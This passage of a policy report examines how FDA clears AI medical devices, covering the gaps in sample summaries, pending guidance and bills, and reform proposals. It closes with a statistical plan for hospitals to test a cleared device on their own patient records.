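Some of the results by race are imprecise because the groups are small. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of the test group, or about 75 people, of whom perhaps 15 have the disease. If the program found 13 of those 15, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 60% to 98%. FDA tells companies to report an interval for every result, but the sample summary has only placeholders because its data are invented. It gives each group's share of the patients but not how many have the disease.

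Finally, everyone in the test had already had an echocardiogram, probably because a doctor suspected a heart problem. According to the sample's model card, the program is meant to help where heart imaging may not be available, and the disease could be much rarer there. If prevalence were 5% instead of 20%, the share of alerts that are correct would fall from 55% to 21%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

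FDA can correct all of this before it issues a final version.

### When the guidance might take effect

Each year, FDA's device centre, CDRH, lists the guidance it hopes to issue. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final AI guidance on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. Two other documents that could strengthen clearance were further behind, on a list of texts "under construction". One covers how companies choose a predicate, and the other covers when they should provide clinical data in a 510(k).

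*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that FDA had moved its AI guidance to the top tier of its guidance priorities for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). The guidance was still a draft, 21 months after FDA published it. The public could comment on the new priorities until 30 November. The list sets goals rather than deadlines, and one document on it had already missed its goal for the previous year.

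FDA's leadership has also changed since. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, resigned effective 4 December, and the government named Sara Brenner to replace him, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). She is the third person to lead the agency in 2026. The device centre can continue its work under a new commissioner, but new leaders sometimes reorder priorities.

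Even if the final version came out promptly, it would mainly affect future submissions. Companies would not have to rewrite the summaries of devices already on the market, so hospitals would be working with the old summaries for years.

### Devices that use generative AI

FDA is also considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. It issued a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (The ASCO Post). Mesko found no authorised device of this kind in September 2026, so the paper would not change the summaries that hospitals read today, but it suggests how FDA might treat the next generation of devices.

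The paper outlines a way to sort these devices by risk, based on how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A program that lists questions for a patient's next appointment would rank low on both, well below one that tells a patient to change a dose today.

AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes the proposed review as an assessment of the device's "competency". The company would first run benchmark tests outside the clinic and then confirm the results in clinical use. Monitoring after sale would depend on the risk. If FDA adopted these ideas, it would be asking for a clinical test and a plan to keep measuring performance, both of which many current summaries lack.

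FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all responded. The AMA, which represents American doctors, has also called for oversight based on risk.

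The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, supports the two axes but warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay useful tools, discourage investment or cause the United States to lose its lead in medical AI. None of these harms is an injury from a bad device, but the Chamber discusses such injuries later in its letter. It points out, for example, that a program can hurt patients by sending them to a doctor too rarely or too often.

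Some of the Chamber's objections are strong. Without objective criteria, two companies could describe similar devices differently and face different demands. Sharp boundaries between risk categories could also encourage companies to design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber wants FDA to publish worked examples and prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of competence. Task-specific results would also help hospitals, which can learn little from a general competence score about how often a program misses a stroke.

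The Chamber also argues, less helpfully for hospitals, that a device's risk rating should guide how much evidence FDA expects but should not decide which route the device takes or whether it has a valid predicate. If FDA agreed, a high-risk rating alone would not keep a generative device out of the 510(k) route, and the weaknesses of comparison with a predicate could carry over to generative devices.

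### Bills and drafts in Congress

Only Congress can change the legal standard for clearance. In October 2026, a senator released draft legislation that would, if passed, give FDA new authorities to oversee AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. New authorities would make clearance a better guide only if they let the agency demand more than equivalence with a predicate, or require monitoring of devices already on sale.

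Some companies agree that the law needs updating. At a House hearing in September 2025, Andrew Ibrahim of Viz.ai, which makes ContaCT, sympathized with FDA because it has to evaluate a technology it is "not really designed to evaluate right now" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Lawmakers Urged to Update FDA Authorities to Keep Up With AI*, 2025). Others in Congress are more worried about overreach. A report from Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate health committee, supports focusing on high-risk uses of AI but urges FDA to stay within the limits Congress has set on regulating decision-support software, according to the College of American Pathologists' *FDA modernization proposals target AI digital tools*.

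Two earlier Senate bills concern what happens after clearance. One, the Health Tech Investment Act of April 2025, would create a Medicare payment system for services that use cleared or approved AI devices, as Sidley's *Medicare Reimbursement Pathway for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains. This would make clearance more valuable to companies without making it better evidence that a device is trustworthy. But if Medicare paid only for devices with published results by age and sex, most companies would probably publish them.

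The other bill, from October 2025, would bind hospitals and other healthcare employers instead of device makers. According to Congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act*, its main provisions would require employers to let clinicians overrule AI recommendations, protect them from retaliation and set up an oversight committee. The bill would not make companies disclose when their programs tend to be wrong, which doctors need to know to decide when to overrule them. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

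Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports his view that such systems should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. His proposal does not address the commercial devices on FDA's list, so it would not help a small hospital that buys its software.

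### What researchers propose

Salih and colleagues want a standard section on trustworthiness in every summary. Readers could then find the same information in the same place, and auditors would no longer have to search for keywords. Companies that have already done the tests would have little extra work, but they might write just one reassuring sentence for each principle. A useful section would therefore require numbers and let a company mark a principle as irrelevant if it explained why. For example, the maker of a program that outlines organs might do this for explainability.

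Abulibdeh and colleagues propose staged trials. For a stroke program, the first stage might test it on stored scans, and the second might run it on new patients without showing doctors the results. A few hospitals could then use it in care, and a randomised trial could follow if a mistake would be serious enough to justify the cost. These stages would fill the largest gap in the evidence, since so few summaries report prospective tests.

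The later stages would also be slow and expensive. The MASAI trial of breast screening enrolled more than 100,000 women, and its final results appeared almost five years after FDA had cleared the version it tested. If FDA had required that trial first, American hospitals would have waited until 2026 for a program that was probably long outdated. It makes more sense to require the later stages only for devices that act with little supervision or whose mistakes doctors are unlikely to catch.

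Lee and colleagues, who studied recalls, suggest that a clearance should lapse if the company does not provide confirmatory data. This would let useful devices reach patients early and still give companies a strong reason to finish their studies. The change would probably require a new law, because a clearance today has no expiry date. Congress would also have to decide what happens to later devices that used the lapsed one as their predicate.

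A deadline would achieve little if the study were too small, as DermaSensor's follow-up study probably is for melanoma in darker skin. FDA would also have to specify how many patients with the disease each important group must include.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies on AI in American hospitals and proposes a broader plan. The plan combines clinical validation before sale with mandatory monitoring, standard disclosures, fairness checks, clear accountability and support for hospitals of different sizes. The studies are too varied to show which of these measures would help patients most. The review also mentions a federal rule that requires disclosures about predictive decision-support tools in health-record software, which is a useful precedent for requiring similar disclosures about medical devices.

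### Testing a cleared device locally

A hospital can test a device on its own patients before buying it, without waiting for these reforms. It can run the program on some of its patients for a month or try it on past records, as FDA's sample summary describes.

A one-month test can be too short to measure sensitivity precisely. Suppose 100 patients have both an ECG and an echocardiogram in that time, and 20 of them have Disease X. If the program finds 17 of the 20, its measured sensitivity is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. The test would be more useful for finding technical faults, such as ECGs that never reach the software.

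The hospital could run a larger test on past records, using its last 1,000 eligible patients who had an echocardiogram within 30 days of an ECG. If the disease is as common as in the sample, about 200 of them have it. Staff would run the program on the stored ECGs and count how many of the 200 it finds.

The hospital should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. In the sample, the company's goal was for the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 75%. With 200 sick patients, the program meets that goal if it finds at least 163. If it finds 150 or fewer, its measured sensitivity is 75% or less and the hospital should not adopt it. A result in between is inconclusive, and the hospital should repeat the test on new patients before deciding. The next table shows how often a program would get each result.

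| True sensitivity at the hospital | Pass (163 or more) | Repeat (151 to 162) | Stop (150 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84%, as published | 85% | 14% | under 1% |
| 80% | 33% | 62% | 5% |
| 75% | 2% | 45% | 53% |
| 70% | under 1% | 5% | 95% |

The test would almost never reject a program that performs as well as its published results, and would rarely pass one with a sensitivity of 75% or less. The outcome is less predictable for programs in between.

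The hospital also needs a limit on false alerts, based on how many extra echocardiograms it can perform. At the published specificity, the program would wrongly flag about 136 of the 800 healthy patients. If the hospital could handle 160 false alerts, it should stop if there are more. A program that matched its published specificity would exceed that limit in about one test in a hundred. Too many false alerts can also do harm. Conteh and colleagues cite research on poorly validated sepsis tools whose frequent alerts made staff less responsive to patients who were getting worse.

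Even 1,000 patients, 200 of them sick, are too few to measure sensitivity precisely in every subgroup. If 19% of the sick patients were 80 or older, as in the sample's test group, there would be only 38 in that age group. If the device found 31 of them, its sensitivity would be 82%, with a confidence interval from about 66% to 92%. A hospital that treats many older patients should look further back in its records for more older patients with the disease. At a hospital where only 5% of patients have it, staff would need about 4,000 consecutive patients to find 200 sick ones. Past records also cover only people whose doctors ordered an echocardiogram, so the hospital should be cautious about using the result to screen everyone else.

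Small hospitals may not have enough records or anyone to analyse them. Conteh and colleagues list unequal capacity to govern AI as one of four main gaps in the present system. Small hospitals with similar patients and machines could pool their records, or ask the company for results from comparable sites. In FDA's sample, every hospital that uses the program can read anonymised reports of the program's successes and failures elsewhere.

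The sample program also recalculates its performance every six months and emails the hospital and the company if the result is outside the expected range. FDA's guidance does not bind companies, but a hospital can require similar checks and alerts in the purchase contract and reserve the right to cancel if the program fails the local test.
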